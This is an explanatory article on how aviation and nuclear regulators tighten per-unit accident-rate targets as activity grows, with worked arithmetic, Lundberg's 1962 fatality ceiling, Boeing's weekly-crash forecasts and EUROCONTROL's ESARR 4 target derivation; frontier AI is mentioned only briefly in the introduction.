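# Tightening per-unit safety targets as activity grows: aviation, nuclear power and frontier AI

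## Why would growth change how safe each flight or reactor must be?

A per-unit safety target limits the accident rate for one unit of activity, such as a flight hour or a reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Aviation and nuclear regulators rely on such targets because designers and operators can act on them one aircraft or plant at a time. But a per-unit target doesn't limit the number of units. If airlines double their flights and each flight stays as safe as before, the expected number of crashes doubles.

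In aviation, nuclear power and frontier AI, the reasoning starts by multiplying the amount of activity by the risk per unit to get the expected number of accidents. If activity grows and the risk per unit stays the same, more accidents can be expected. European air traffic planners responded with targets that lower the permitted risk per flight as traffic rises. International advisers on nuclear safety set stricter targets for new reactors than for old ones, though not necessarily because the number of reactors was growing. The same question now arises for frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) as their number and use grow.

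### Rate times exposure

The expected number of accidents in a year is the accident rate per unit multiplied by the exposure, which is the amount of activity at risk in that year:

expected accidents = rate per unit × exposure

Large Western-built jets had 129 fatal accidents worldwide in 207.4 million flights between 1990 and 2002, according to *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft method from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. That is about 0.62 fatal accidents per million flights, or ten a year at roughly 16 million flights a year.

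Reactor accidents are far rarer, and an expected number of one does not mean that an accident is certain. Take an invented fleet of 400 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of severe core damage. The expected number of accidents is 0.04 a year, or one in 25 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Potential Exposure in Nuclear Safety* (1995) explains that when the expected number, which is frequency multiplied by time, is below about 0.1, it is also close to the probability of at least one event. Over longer periods the two numbers differ, and the probability is 1 − e^(−ft), where f is the frequency and t the time. Over 25 years, the invented fleet has an expected number of one accident but a 63% chance of at least one.

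These formulas assume that accidents are independent and happen at a constant rate. Multiplying by exposure also assumes that adding units doesn't change the accident rate of existing ones. That isn't true of mid-air collisions, whose risk grows faster than traffic.

### How fast the rate must fall

Suppose activity grows by a fraction g each year. Next year's exposure is then (1 + g) times this year's. To keep the product the same, the rate must shrink to 1/(1 + g) of its old value, so the required yearly fall is

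1 − 1/(1 + g) = g/(1 + g)

If traffic grows 5% a year, the accident rate must fall by 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, a year to keep the expected number of accidents constant. Traffic doubles in about 14 years at that pace, so the accident rate has to halve every 14 years. The required percentage cut is always smaller than the percentage growth, and the gap widens as growth speeds up. Activity that doubles every year requires a 50% cut each year, and activity that grows tenfold in a year requires a 90% cut.

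Planners sometimes use a shortcut and cut the permitted rate by g each year. In a worked example, EUROCONTROL assumed that traffic would grow by 5.3% a year and cut the permitted rates by 5.3% a year from 2004 to 2015. Eleven such cuts leave a factor of 0.55. The exact formula gives a yearly cut of 5.0% and a factor of 0.57, so the shortcut is only slightly too strict. The choice of forecast has a larger effect. EUROCONTROL recommended the high scenario of 5.3% as a safety margin, but the most likely figure was 3.7%. If traffic had grown at 3.7% and the rates had met the stricter targets, expected accidents would have fallen by about 18% over the period instead of staying roughly level.

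### What the targets measure

In aviation, the usual per-unit target is the target level of safety (TLS), the highest accident rate that designers may allow an air traffic system to have. *Target level of safety for Chinese airspace* describes how planners calculate the collision risk at a proposed minimum distance between aircraft. The distance is large enough if that risk is below the TLS. For collisions in cruising flight, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has a TLS of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours for each dimension in which aircraft keep apart. Under Europe's broader target, air traffic management (the services that keep aircraft apart and organise their flow) may directly contribute to no more than 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours, according to *Quantitative Safety Levels* (SKYbrary Aviation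 Safety, 2024).

Nuclear regulators more often limit core damage frequency (CDF) and large release frequency (LRF). CDF is the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's core is severely damaged, and LRF is the estimated yearly chance that a reactor releases a large amount of radioactive material. LRF should be lower, because a containment building can hold back what escapes from a damaged core. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, found that countries define "large" differently. Some use a quantity, such as 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, and others use an effect, such as the need to move people away for a long time. Equal LRF figures from two countries may therefore refer to different kinds of accident.

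Severe accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate a CDF from accident records. They calculate it instead by probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which combines the failure chances of equipment and people into the frequency of whole accidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed the country's reactors, gave a simplified example in the 1992 revision of its report *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Suppose the main pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down, but the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Multiplying the two gives a chance of 1 in 10 million per year that both fail. The multiplication is valid only if nothing that stops the pumps can also disable the shutdown system. Analysts trace many thousands of such sequences for one plant and add up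 the results.

IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) divides a full PSA into three levels, with Levels 2 and 3 usually starting from the results of the level before. Level 1 estimates how often the fuel is damaged, which gives the CDF. Level 2 traces how damaged fuel could lead to a release and gives the LRF. Level 3 estimates the harm to health and the contamination of land and food.

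### One passenger and one industry

Individual risk is the chance of harm to one person who uses or lives near a technology. Societal risk is the expected number and size of accidents across a population or industry. Growth affects them differently, and much of the disagreement about tightening targets stems from which of the two a regulator has in mind.

At the 1990–2002 rate for jets, a passenger who took ten flights a year had about a 1 in 160,000 chance each year of boarding a flight that ended in a fatal accident. The chance of dying was lower still, since some people survive such accidents. HSE put the average risk of death on British roads at about 1 in 10,000 a year, about sixteen times higher. Measured by individual risk, flying looked like a modest addition to the ordinary risks of life, but at the same accident rate the industry as a whole had ten fatal accidents a year.

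If traffic doubles and the fatal accident rate per flight stays the same, a passenger who takes ten flights a year faces the same risk as before, but the industry's fatal accidents double to twenty a year. If traffic doubles because the same people fly twice as often, their yearly risk doubles too, but so does the amount they travel. Individual risk can also be high when the total number of deaths is low. In a hypothetical trade of 500 divers, each with a 1 in 500 chance of dying per year, one death a year is expected. The country would barely notice, but each diver runs a risk that few other workers would accept.

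The same is true of reactors. Someone living beside a nuclear power station faces the risk from that station, and building another several hundred kilometres away adds very little to that person's risk. But the country could have a major accident at any of its stations. HSE therefore held that society's concern is the greater risk from "the whole family of plants".

Societal risk is more than the sum of individual risks, because people react more strongly to one accident with many deaths than to the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. Some regulators build this reaction into their limits. The Dutch limit in the survey by Gordon and colleagues is 1 in 1,000 per year divided by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Britain's regulator uses a level of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 100 people.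 That level is a per-unit target because it applies to each site, so the national total still rises with the number of sites.

Averages of rare disasters can also mislead. The IAEA report gives the example of an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and a toll of 1,000 deaths. The expected toll is one death a year, but any real year brings either no deaths or about 1,000. The report concludes that the average is useful only over periods much longer than the usual gap between accidents. An airline regulator with ten accidents a year can see the total change within a decade, but a nuclear regulator who wants to hold the expected total constant must rely on a calculated number that may never show up in the accident record.

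### The rules a regulator might choose

Under a constant-rate rule, the per-unit target stays the same, so expected accidents rise as activity grows. A regulator can adopt this rule unintentionally by leaving an old target in place. According to *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets* (2016), many aviation targets were set decades earlier and don't refer to a particular future year.

A constant-total rule lowers the accident rate allowed per flight or reactor as activity grows, so that the expected number of accidents per year does not rise. EUROCONTROL drew this rule from ATM 2000+, a European strategy under which the number of accidents caused by air traffic management must not increase.

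A falling-total rule goes further and requires fewer accidents each year even as activity grows. At the extreme, the permitted total is zero. ICAO's *Safety* gives the shared target of its 193 member countries as no fatalities by 2030, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Acceptable level of safety performance* sets the standard at no airline accidents with deaths or serious injuries. The expected total is the accident rate multiplied by the amount of flying, so it is zero only if the rate is zero or nobody flies. A zero target can therefore serve as an aspiration, but an engineer cannot derive a design limit from it.

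A regulator might instead require whatever safety is worth its cost. The European research project ASTER (2010) tried to extend this approach to the whole air transport system. The rule doesn't set in advance how per-unit targets should change as activity grows, because that depends on what the next safety measure costs and how much harm it prevents.

The table applies the other rules to an invented fleet that starts with 10 million flights a year and one accident per million flights. Traffic grows by 5% a year. In this example, the falling-total rule cuts expected accidents by 3% a year. Rates are in accidents per million flights.

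| Year | Flights (millions) | Constant rate: rate | Constant rate: accidents | Constant total: rate | Constant total: accidents | Falling total: rate | Falling total: accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 1.00 | 12.8 | 0.78 | 10.0 | 0.67 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 0.61 | 10.0 | 0.45 | 7.4 |
| 15 | 20.8 | 1.00 | 20.8 | 0.48 | 10.0 | 0.30 | 6.3 |
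| 20 | 26.5 | 1.00 | 26.5 | 0.38 | 10.0 | 0.20 | 5.4 |

Over years 1 to 20, the constant-rate rule permits about 347 accidents in total, the constant-total rule 200 and the falling-total rule about 148. Holding the yearly total constant requires each flight in year 20 to be more than two and a half times as safe as at the start. Passengers also benefit. For someone who takes ten flights a year, the yearly chance of being in an accident falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 265,000, although individual risk alone would not have justified the change.

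A falling accident rate does not by itself keep the total number of accidents from rising. ICAO's *Goal 1* includes a target of decreasing the global accident rate, counted per million departures. If the invented fleet's rate fell by 2% a year, the fleet would meet such a target every year, but accidents would still climb from 10 to nearly 18 by year 20. The rate has to fall by g/(1 + g) each year for the total to stop rising.

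In 1988 Britain's nuclear regulator, HSE, concluded that one considerable accident per 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. If that risk is spread evenly, each of 20 reactors is allowed a 1 in 200,000 chance of such an accident per year, and each of 40 reactors half that. In its 1992 revision, HSE still held that there must be a maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but judged it difficult or impossible to say what that number was, because nobody knew the risks of future designs and decisions on new stations would come one at a time, perhaps from competing companies. It settled for a limit on the risk of a major accident at any one plant.

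## Who first argued that aviation's accident rate must fall as traffic grows?

Bo Lundberg, an engineer and director general of the Aeronautical Research Institute of Sweden, made this argument in *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation* (1962), a lecture to an aeronautics congress in Stockholm that his institute published as reports in 1963 and 1964. He set a ceiling for the world's airlines by choosing a tolerable number of deaths per year, and compared it with the traffic he expected. Thirty years later, HSE declined to set a national ceiling for reactors. Others may have made the argument before Lundberg, but he traced his version to a note on metal fatigue that he wrote in 1958. The American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg cited him in 1981.

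### Lundberg's ceiling on deaths

Lundberg began with the fatality rate in ICAO's member countries, which had improved until about 1953 and then stayed around 1.1 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles for nearly a decade (a passenger-mile is one passenger carried one mile). The risk to a single traveller was small, since by Lundberg's figures someone would have had to fly non-stop for about 50 years before dying in a crash became likely. But he thought that people judged aviation by how often they heard about disasters, whether or not they flew.

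Traffic in ICAO countries was growing by about 12% a year. Lundberg assumed that growth would slow to 5% by 2000, but traffic that year would still be about 14 times as large as in 1962. At an unchanged fatality rate, around 30,000 people a year would die on scheduled flights worldwide early in the 21st century. He expected charter flights to double that toll by about 2010, with three or four headline disasters every day.

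Lundberg based his target on the number of deaths he thought the public would tolerate each year. The ICAO countries had about 800 passenger deaths a year, which already worried the public, so he assumed that confidence required fewer than half as many and settled on 400 for the whole world. He expected 450 billion passenger-miles in 1980, so 400 deaths would mean a rate of 0.9 per billion passenger-miles. He rounded this to 1.0 as the goal for that year, which allowed 450 deaths. The existing rate was 11 times higher than the goal.

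Lundberg then converted the death rate into a rate of accidents, which engineers can design against. At an average speed of 350 miles per hour, one death per billion passenger-miles equals 0.35 deaths per million passenger-hours. If 70% of the people on board die in a fatal accident, this rate equals one fatal accident per 2 million flight hours. Airlines were having about three fatal accidents per million hours, so the hourly rate had to fall sixfold. The factor is smaller than 11 because Lundberg expected aircraft to cover more miles in each hour and crashes to become easier to survive.

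Lundberg also drew the curve that would have held deaths at 400 a year, a constant-total rule. He considered it desirable in theory but unattainable in practice, because the safety of aircraft in service depends on decisions made 10 to 15 years earlier. He preferred fixed goals about 15 years apart, and his tentative figures for the later ones allowed annual deaths to rise to between 480 and 720 in 1995 and between 625 and 1,000 in 2010. He forecast that traffic would grow more than fivefold from 1980 to 2010, while the permitted rate would fall by a factor of between 2.5 and 4. He left open whether the extra deaths were acceptable.

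Lundberg's limit tightened as the whole industry's traffic grew, regardless of the size of any one fleet. He wanted manufacturers to treat each type of aircraft as if it were the only one in the world. He argued that a looser limit for small fleets would raise the overall accident rate as manufacturers introduced more types. A stricter limit for large fleets, he argued, would penalize manufacturers for selling more aircraft, and nobody could know in advance how large a fleet would become. He made an exception for large aircraft because a crash with several hundred people on board does more damage to confidence. He suggested that aircraft with more than about 75 seats should be at least five times as safe per flight hour as smaller ones.

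Regulators would then divide the permitted risk among the possible causes of an accident. Lundberg allotted about one crash per billion flight hours to structural fatigue, in which repeated loads crack the airframe. With the traffic he expected, that meant one fatigue crash worldwide every 30 to 40 years. He thought this method was necessary because he doubted that learning from each accident, as the industry already did, could do better than hold the overall accident rate constant.

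Lundberg's claim about public confidence was the weak point of his argument. He supported it with quotations from aviation magazines and research on the fear of flying, but the ceiling of 400 deaths was his own assumption. Traffic was also growing by 12% a year despite the accidents. He was sure it would have grown much faster with fewer crashes, but he could not test this. The growth argument reached general readers later in the 1960s, when Time's *Safety in the Air* warned that casualties would climb as more people flew unless the chance of an accident, then about one in a million, fell further.

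### One crash a week

By the early 1990s, the accident rate of large jets had been roughly level for 15 years, at about 1.5 hull losses per million flights. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond repair. Earl Weener, a chief engineer at Boeing, expected the rate to keep edging down. But in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (1992), he forecast that there could be five more accidents a year by 2005, because flights would increase faster than the rate fell. Much like Lundberg, whom he didn't mention, he was concerned that the public would take a rising number of crashes as a sign that flying was becoming less safe. Weener wanted the number of accidents per year to level off by 2005, which amounts to a constant-total rule.

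Time's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* reported a Boeing forecast of 20 to 25 fatal hull losses a year by 2005, or one every two to three weeks, up from about 13 a year in the 1980s. In November 1996, The Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines Seek to Boost Safety for World's Skies* reported a bleaker Boeing forecast of one major accident every week within ten years. It was based on a rate of about 1.8 accidents per million departures, which had been flat for several years.

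Later versions of the forecast gave different dates. *World Airlines Meet to Discuss Safety* (Los Angeles Times, November 1997) described airlines' fear of a weekly crash as traffic doubled by 2010. The *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) of the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security cited a Boeing projection of an "almost weekly" crash by 2015. *The NASA Aviation Safety Program* (2000), by Jaiwon Shin of NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, used a Boeing chart and gave a figure of 50 or more major accidents a year if traffic doubled or tripled by 2017.

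The arithmetic is correct, although the earliest date was somewhat implausible. One crash a week is 52 a year, which would take about 29 million departures at 1.8 accidents per million, or 35 million at 1.5. Large Western-built jets made roughly 16 million flights a year between 1990 and 2002, according to EUROCONTROL's figures, so traffic had to grow by 80% to 120%. Reaching that level by 2006 would have required growth of at least 6% a year, but 3% to 4% a year was enough to reach it by 2015.

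The word "crash" made the forecast sound worse than it was, because many hull losses kill nobody. The same EUROCONTROL figures give 0.62 fatal accidents per million flights, well under half the hull-loss rate. If flights doubled to 32 million, that rate would produce about 20 fatal accidents a year, or one every two and a half weeks, close to the Boeing forecast that Time reported. The Christian Science Monitor also wrote that the accident rate itself was likely to rise with the number of departures, but the Boeing spokesman it quoted had said only that the number of accidents would rise even if the rate stayed flat.

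The accident rate fell, so weekly crashes never occurred. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the rate was down to 0.70 hull losses per million departures in 2006–2015.

### What the US commission asked for

President Clinton set up the White House commission in the summer of 1996, after TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York, and Vice President Al Gore led it. The commission called on government and industry to cut the US fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. Its stated reason was traffic growth. By the commission's count, the rate had stayed at a low 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures for two decades, so the number of accidents would increase with traffic unless the rate fell.

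The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security chose a larger cut than traffic growth required. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Safer Skies Initiative Has Taken Initial Steps to Reduce Accident Rates* (2000) that fatal accidents in US commercial aviation could rise from six a year in the mid-1990s to nine in 2007 if the accident rate stayed constant. Cutting the rate by a third would have kept the number at six, and cutting it fivefold would have left fewer than two. The commission chose the fivefold cut because experts at NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, were confident that they could achieve it with the right resources. Lundberg, by contrast, had worked back to a rate from a tolerable total.

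In 1996 the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, declared a goal of zero accidents, but the commission considered a fivefold (80%) cut in the fatal accident rate more realistic (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2007). By 2007 the rate had fallen by about 65%.

In 1998 the FAA adopted the 80% goal for Safer Skies, a joint programme with industry whose airline group was the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The goal was again a limit on a rate, but its sponsors had not settled which one. GAO described it in fatal accidents per million flight hours, while Duke (2003), in *Safer Skies*, gave it per 100,000 departures. If flights become longer, the rate per hour can fall even though each flight is as dangerous as before.

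For general aviation, which covers private, business and other non-airline flying, Safer Skies instead set a limit on the total number of fatal accidents, 350 in 2007. There had been 354 in 1999, and the FAA expected flight hours to grow by nearly 19% by 2007, so meeting the goal required the rate to fall by about 17%. This was far less than the 80% cut that Safer Skies set as the goal for airlines. GAO thought the general aviation goal was too easy, particularly because the interim limit of 379 a year was 7% above the 1999 number. A limit on total accidents automatically requires a lower rate as flying grows, but the limit can still be set too high.

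Other organisations set rate goals for the same reason. NASA wanted to cut the accident rate fivefold within ten years and tenfold within 25, and Shin warned that a weekly accident would damage public confidence and slow the market's growth. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, aimed to halve the hull-loss rate by 2004. FlightGlobal reported that IATA's director general, Pierre Jeanniot, expected growth of 6% to 7% a year and feared that a rising number of accidents would frighten passengers even if the rate stayed constant. If flights had grown that fast from 1997, halving the rate by 2004 would have reduced yearly hull losses by a fifth to a quarter.

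The claim about public tolerance was still an assumption, as it had been in 1962. Transport Canada's *Background*, a note on safety management, said "it is assumed" that the public would not accept any appreciable increase in accidents.

### ICAO's global goals

ICAO has changed the form of its safety targets several times. According to ICAO, the targets in the 2007 edition of its global safety plan were to reduce the total number of fatal accidents and deaths and to cut accident rates significantly. A later edition replaced these targets with deadlines for countries to put safety oversight systems in place.

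The current plan, ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2025), covers 2026 to 2028. ICAO's Assembly endorsed it in 2025, according to Mexico Business News's *ICAO Assembly Adopts Global Frameworks for Aviation Safety*. Its main goal is still "zero fatalities in commercial operations by 2030 and beyond", as worded in Uniting Aviation's *ICAO's Global Aviation Safety Plan*. ICAO calls the goal aspirational. The goal limits total fatalities, and traffic growth helps to explain why ICAO chose 2030 but not why it chose zero. The previous edition had the same goal, and ICAO's *Goals and Targets* explained that forecasters expected traffic to double by 2030, which was also the target year of the United Nations' development goals.

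The plan's more practical target is a lower accident rate. ICAO's *Proposed Goals, Targets and Indicators for the 2026-2028 Edition of the GASP* (2024) called for countries, regions and industry to decrease the rate by 2028, both globally and in each region, with a five-year average and 2025 as the baseline, but did not specify by how much. Lundberg based his goal for 1980 on a tolerable number of accidents and a traffic forecast, whereas neither this target nor the target of zero was set that way.

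## How did European air traffic control turn traffic growth into a numerical target?

European planners first set the number of accidents, then used a traffic forecast to calculate the highest accident rate they could permit. In its current plan, which came later, ICAO aims for a lower accident rate but does not calculate one from a forecast.

In 2000, the transport ministers of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), a group of some 40 countries, adopted a strategy called ATM 2000+. Its safety objective was that the number of accidents caused by air traffic management must not rise. ICAO's *Main Characteristics of the EUROCONTROL ATM 2000+ Strategy*, which summarizes the version updated by ministers in 2003, forecast that European air traffic management would handle twice as many flights by 2020, growth of about 4% a year. To meet the objective, the rate of these accidents per flight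 had to halve in 17 years.

EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission turned the objective into a number. Its *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), a regulatory requirement usually known as ESARR 4, sets a maximum of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours, or 2.31 per 100 million flights. The limit applies to commercial aircraft accidents to which air traffic management contributed directly, meaning that the accident would not have happened without that contribution. Accidents include events that cause serious injury or major damage to the aircraft, even if nobody dies.

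### Dividing a fixed total by future traffic

The full derivation is in a separate paper, SRC Policy Document 1. EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) explains how a country can repeat it with its own figures:

target = (accidents per year × share due to air traffic management) ÷ flight hours in 2015

The calculation uses the average number of accidents per year from past records, which for Europe covered 1988 to 1999. Experts then review the causes of these accidents and decide what share air traffic management directly contributed to. For Europe the share was 2%. Multiplying the average by this share gives the yearly number of accidents that must not rise. Dividing that number by the flight hours forecast for 2015 gives the target. Traffic growth affects the target only through this forecast, so the more growth planners expect, the lower the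 target.

A hypothetical country with 18 accidents in those 12 years averaged 1.5 a year. At a 2% share, air traffic management contributed directly to 0.03 accidents a year, or one every 33 years. The country had 1.2 million flight hours in 2003. EUROCONTROL offered three growth scenarios for countries without their own forecast, which give the following results.

| Yearly traffic growth | Flight hours in 2015 (millions) | Target per 100 million flight hours |
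|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (low) | 1.61 | 1.86 |
| 3.6% (baseline) | 1.83 | 1.64 |
| 4.7% (high) | 2.08 | 1.44 |

The country then compares its result with the European figure of 1.55. Under the low and baseline scenarios its own result is looser, so it has to use 1.55. Under the high scenario its own result of 1.44 is stricter, and it may use 1.44, 1.55 or a figure lower than both. The choice of forecast therefore determines whether the country's own accident record can affect its target. EUROCONTROL preferred the high scenario unless a country had reasons to use another.

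Neither ESARR 4 nor the 2004 guidance gives the growth rate behind the 1.55 figure. Both refer to SRC Policy Document 1 for the calculation. Readers need that rate to work out how much of the target's strictness is due to growth. In the invented example, the high-growth scenario gives a target 23% lower than the low-growth one.

The European figure is also approximate, although it is given to three digits. ESARR 4 itself describes it as an "order of magnitude". EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* (2005) says that the commission combined historical data with professional judgement because its review of European safety data had found gaps and inconsistencies. Incomplete records can make air traffic management look safer than it is, so a target based on them alone could have been too strict.

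The commission still wanted a number because countries might interpret a verbal scale of frequencies differently, and because a manufacturer can design equipment to meet a share of a numerical target without analysing the whole air traffic system. Like Lundberg's limit for aircraft, the European figure is a total that has to be divided among the parts, but ESARR 4 did not specify how to divide it.

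### One number for many years

A rule that followed traffic exactly would lower the target every year. The commission planned to test its assumptions periodically, but EUROCONTROL said it would avoid changing the figure too often, so that designers would not face a "moving target". Lundberg had preferred fixed goals for a similar reason.

The result is a single figure calculated for 2015, which countries were to start applying by 2004. While traffic was still below the 2015 forecast, the figure was stricter than the objective required. In 2003, 33 European countries had about 10.8 million flight hours under air traffic control, according to a table in *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting* (2006) by Peter Brooker, an air traffic researcher at Cranfield University. At that level of traffic, the target rate of 1.55 per 100 million hours would allow one accident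 with a direct contribution from air traffic management every six years. If traffic grew 3.6% a year, the same rate would allow one every four years by 2015. These are rough figures, since not all of those hours were commercial flights.

If traffic keeps growing after 2015 and the per-unit target stays the same, the permitted number of accidents rises above the level that ATM 2000+ was meant to hold.

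### A second calculation for 2015

Some navigation projects had trouble applying the ESARR 4 figure because people disagreed about where air traffic management ends and what counts as its direct contribution to accidents. In the draft annex on navigation targets, EUROCONTROL therefore proposed separate targets for each type of accident and phase of flight. These targets cover all causes, and the share due to air traffic management can be worked out afterwards.

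EUROCONTROL based its target for mid-air collisions on the period from 1990 to 2002, when three large Western-built jets were in fatal mid-air collisions in 207.4 million flights, or 1.4 per 100 million. Near-miss reports in Britain had been falling by about 4.5% a year, and EUROCONTROL assumed that the collision risk had fallen as fast. It therefore multiplied the average by 0.69 to estimate a rate of 1.0 for 2004. To offset traffic growth of 5.3% a year, it multiplied that rate by 0.55, which gave a target of 0.55 per 100 million flights for 2015. EUROCONTROL attributed 72% of mid-air collisions directly to air traffic management, so the target for those collisions was about 0.4 per 100 million flights.

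The starting accident rate is very uncertain because it is based on only three accidents. According to EUROCONTROL, even with five accidents, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2 times the estimate.

EUROCONTROL used the high traffic growth forecast of 5.3% so that the objective would hold even if traffic grew that fast. It accepted that the targets might be too demanding, in which case planners could reconsider how likely high growth was.

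To compare the results with ESARR 4, EUROCONTROL had to add non-fatal accidents and then count only the share due to air traffic management. The next table shows both conversions. In controlled flight into terrain, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle.

| Accident type | Fatal cases, 1990–2002 | All accidents per fatal accident | Direct share of air traffic management | 2015 target for that share, per 100 million flights |
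|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiway collision | 0 | 97.1 | 10% | 2 |
| Runway collision | 7 | 1.3 | 18.1% | 0.4 |
| Mid-air collision | 3 | 1.0 | 72% | 0.4 |
| Wake turbulence | 1 | 9.1 | 6.9% | 0.1 |
| Controlled flight into terrain | 34 | 1.3 | 4.3% | 0.2 |
| Landing accident | 20 | 11.9 | 1% (assumed) | 0.6 |

The targets add up to 3.7 per 100 million flights. At an average of 1.5 hours per flight, that is 2.5 per 100 million flight hours, or 1.6 times the ESARR 4 figure. EUROCONTROL considered this good agreement, given the uncertainties.

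The first calculation used accidents in Europe and a single share of 2%, while the second used large jets worldwide and a separate share for each type of accident. The second total is higher mainly because of taxiway collisions, which make up more than half of it. No large Western-built jet had a fatal taxiway collision in the 13 years of data. EUROCONTROL used a risk model to estimate the equivalent of 0.7 fatal cases, then multiplied by 97 because nearly all taxiway collisions are minor. Without taxiway collisions, the total would be about 1.1 per 100 million flight hours, which is stricter than ESARR 4's 1.55. The second calculation therefore confirms the order of magnitude of the first, but it can't show whether 1.55 is too strict or too loose.

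The choice of forecast matters less. With growth of 3.7% instead of 5.3%, the answer would have been about 3.0 instead of 2.5.

### The same cut for every risk

The annex applied the factor of 0.55 to every type of accident. EUROCONTROL called this "a very coarse approach" and thought it very unlikely to be the best way to manage risk. It gave the example of non-precision approaches, in which crews land without a signal from the ground to guide them down at the right angle. These made up only about 8% of approaches but accounted for 16 of the 19 fatal cases of controlled flight into terrain on final approach.

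For Europe in 2004, EUROCONTROL put the risk of such an accident at about 6 per billion precision approaches and 340 per billion non-precision approaches. The same proportional cut lowers the first figure to about 3 and the second to about 190. Installing precision guidance at more airports could reduce risk far more than making precision approaches twice as safe. Some of the difference may arise because airports without the equipment are more dangerous in other ways, but the two risks differ by a factor of nearly 60, so the equipment could still matter a lot even if other causes explain much of the gap.

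This objection concerns how planners divide the total, which could still follow traffic. A regulator could keep the limit on all accidents and look for the cheapest reductions, whatever type of accident they prevent. A proportional cut also assumes that each risk grows in proportion to traffic. Europe's later SESAR research programme assumed that the risk of mid-air collisions grows with the square of traffic.

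### ICAO's target for collisions

ICAO's target for collisions in cruising flight is five fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each of three dimensions, because aircraft can lose separation vertically, sideways or along the route. Brooker's *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges* (2007) gives the total for collisions from any cause as 15 fatal accidents per billion flight hours.

This is close to the ESARR 4 figure of 1.55, but the two limits cover different accidents. ICAO's covers fatal collisions in cruising flight, whoever caused them. ESARR 4's covers all types of accident, fatal or not, in every phase of flight, if air traffic management contributed directly. EUROCONTROL's draft target for fatal collisions in cruising flight in 2015 was about 1.6 per billion flight hours, roughly a ninth of ICAO's total.

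Brooker also describes another way to set targets, which British air traffic planners used. They drew a trend line through past accident rates, extended it to the year for which they were designing a system, and used the rate at that point as the target for all accidents. They then assigned a share of that target to mid-air collisions. The target depends on how fast accident rates have been falling and does not use the traffic forecast.

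According to EUROCONTROL's figures, the worldwide rate of fatal accidents for large jets fell by about 4.5% a year between 1990 and 2002. To keep the number of accidents level, the rate has to fall by 3.6% a year if traffic grows by 3.7%, the most likely forecast, and by 5.0% if it grows by 5.3%, the high forecast. Continuing the trend would therefore have met the ATM 2000+ objective in the first case and narrowly missed it in the second. Tying the target to traffic growth required little more than aviation was already achieving. It would have made a bigger difference if progress had slowed, because that would have loosened targets based on the trend but not those based on traffic growth.

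### Whose accidents must not increase?

ATM 2000+ set its objective for Europe as a whole. The 2004 guidance lets a country with a better record than the European figure of 1.55 adopt that figure anyway. If every country stays at or below it, the European total stays within its limit, but accidents in the safest countries may increase.

EUROCONTROL noted that some countries read the objective more strictly, to mean that the number of accidents must not increase in any one country. On that reading, the invented country with a result of 1.44 could not relax its target to 1.55. Countries with fast-growing traffic would also have to cut their rates faster than the rest, even if their airspace was already among the safest. The Europe-wide reading spreads the burden more evenly, but it doesn't guarantee people who live in or fly over a safe country that it will stay as safe.

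Small countries have a more basic problem, because they have almost no accidents to count. Hungary had 149,000 controlled flight hours in 2003, according to Brooker's table. At the European rate, it would expect an accident with a direct contribution from air traffic management about once every 430 years. Twelve years of records will almost certainly contain none, and the formula then gives a target of zero.

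Under the guidance, a country with no recorded accidents can search ICAO's database for any that its own records missed, or adopt the European figure. A country that has had accidents, but none due to air traffic management, can use the European share of 2% or ask experts to estimate its own. The "national" target for many countries is therefore mostly or entirely the European one. EUROCONTROL did not present the method as mandatory or even as best practice, and suggested that future methods might use incidents instead of accidents.

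Incidents are more common than accidents, but European countries did not report them consistently. Brooker compared reports linked to the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2003 Belgium had 42 reports in 108,000 flight hours, and France had 21 in almost 2 million. Belgium's rate was 37 times as high, which reflects differences in reporting more than differences in safety. About half of the countries supplied no reports. ESARR 4 has four classes of events less serious than accidents, and in 2001 it set no numerical limit for any of them because the commission was waiting for better data.

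### Should collision warnings count?

ACAS is one of aviation's safety nets, systems that step in when normal separation has failed. Another, Short Term Conflict Alert, warns controllers on the ground. EUROCONTROL's policy was that an air traffic system had to meet its target without help from safety nets. Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets*, rejected the policy as invalid.

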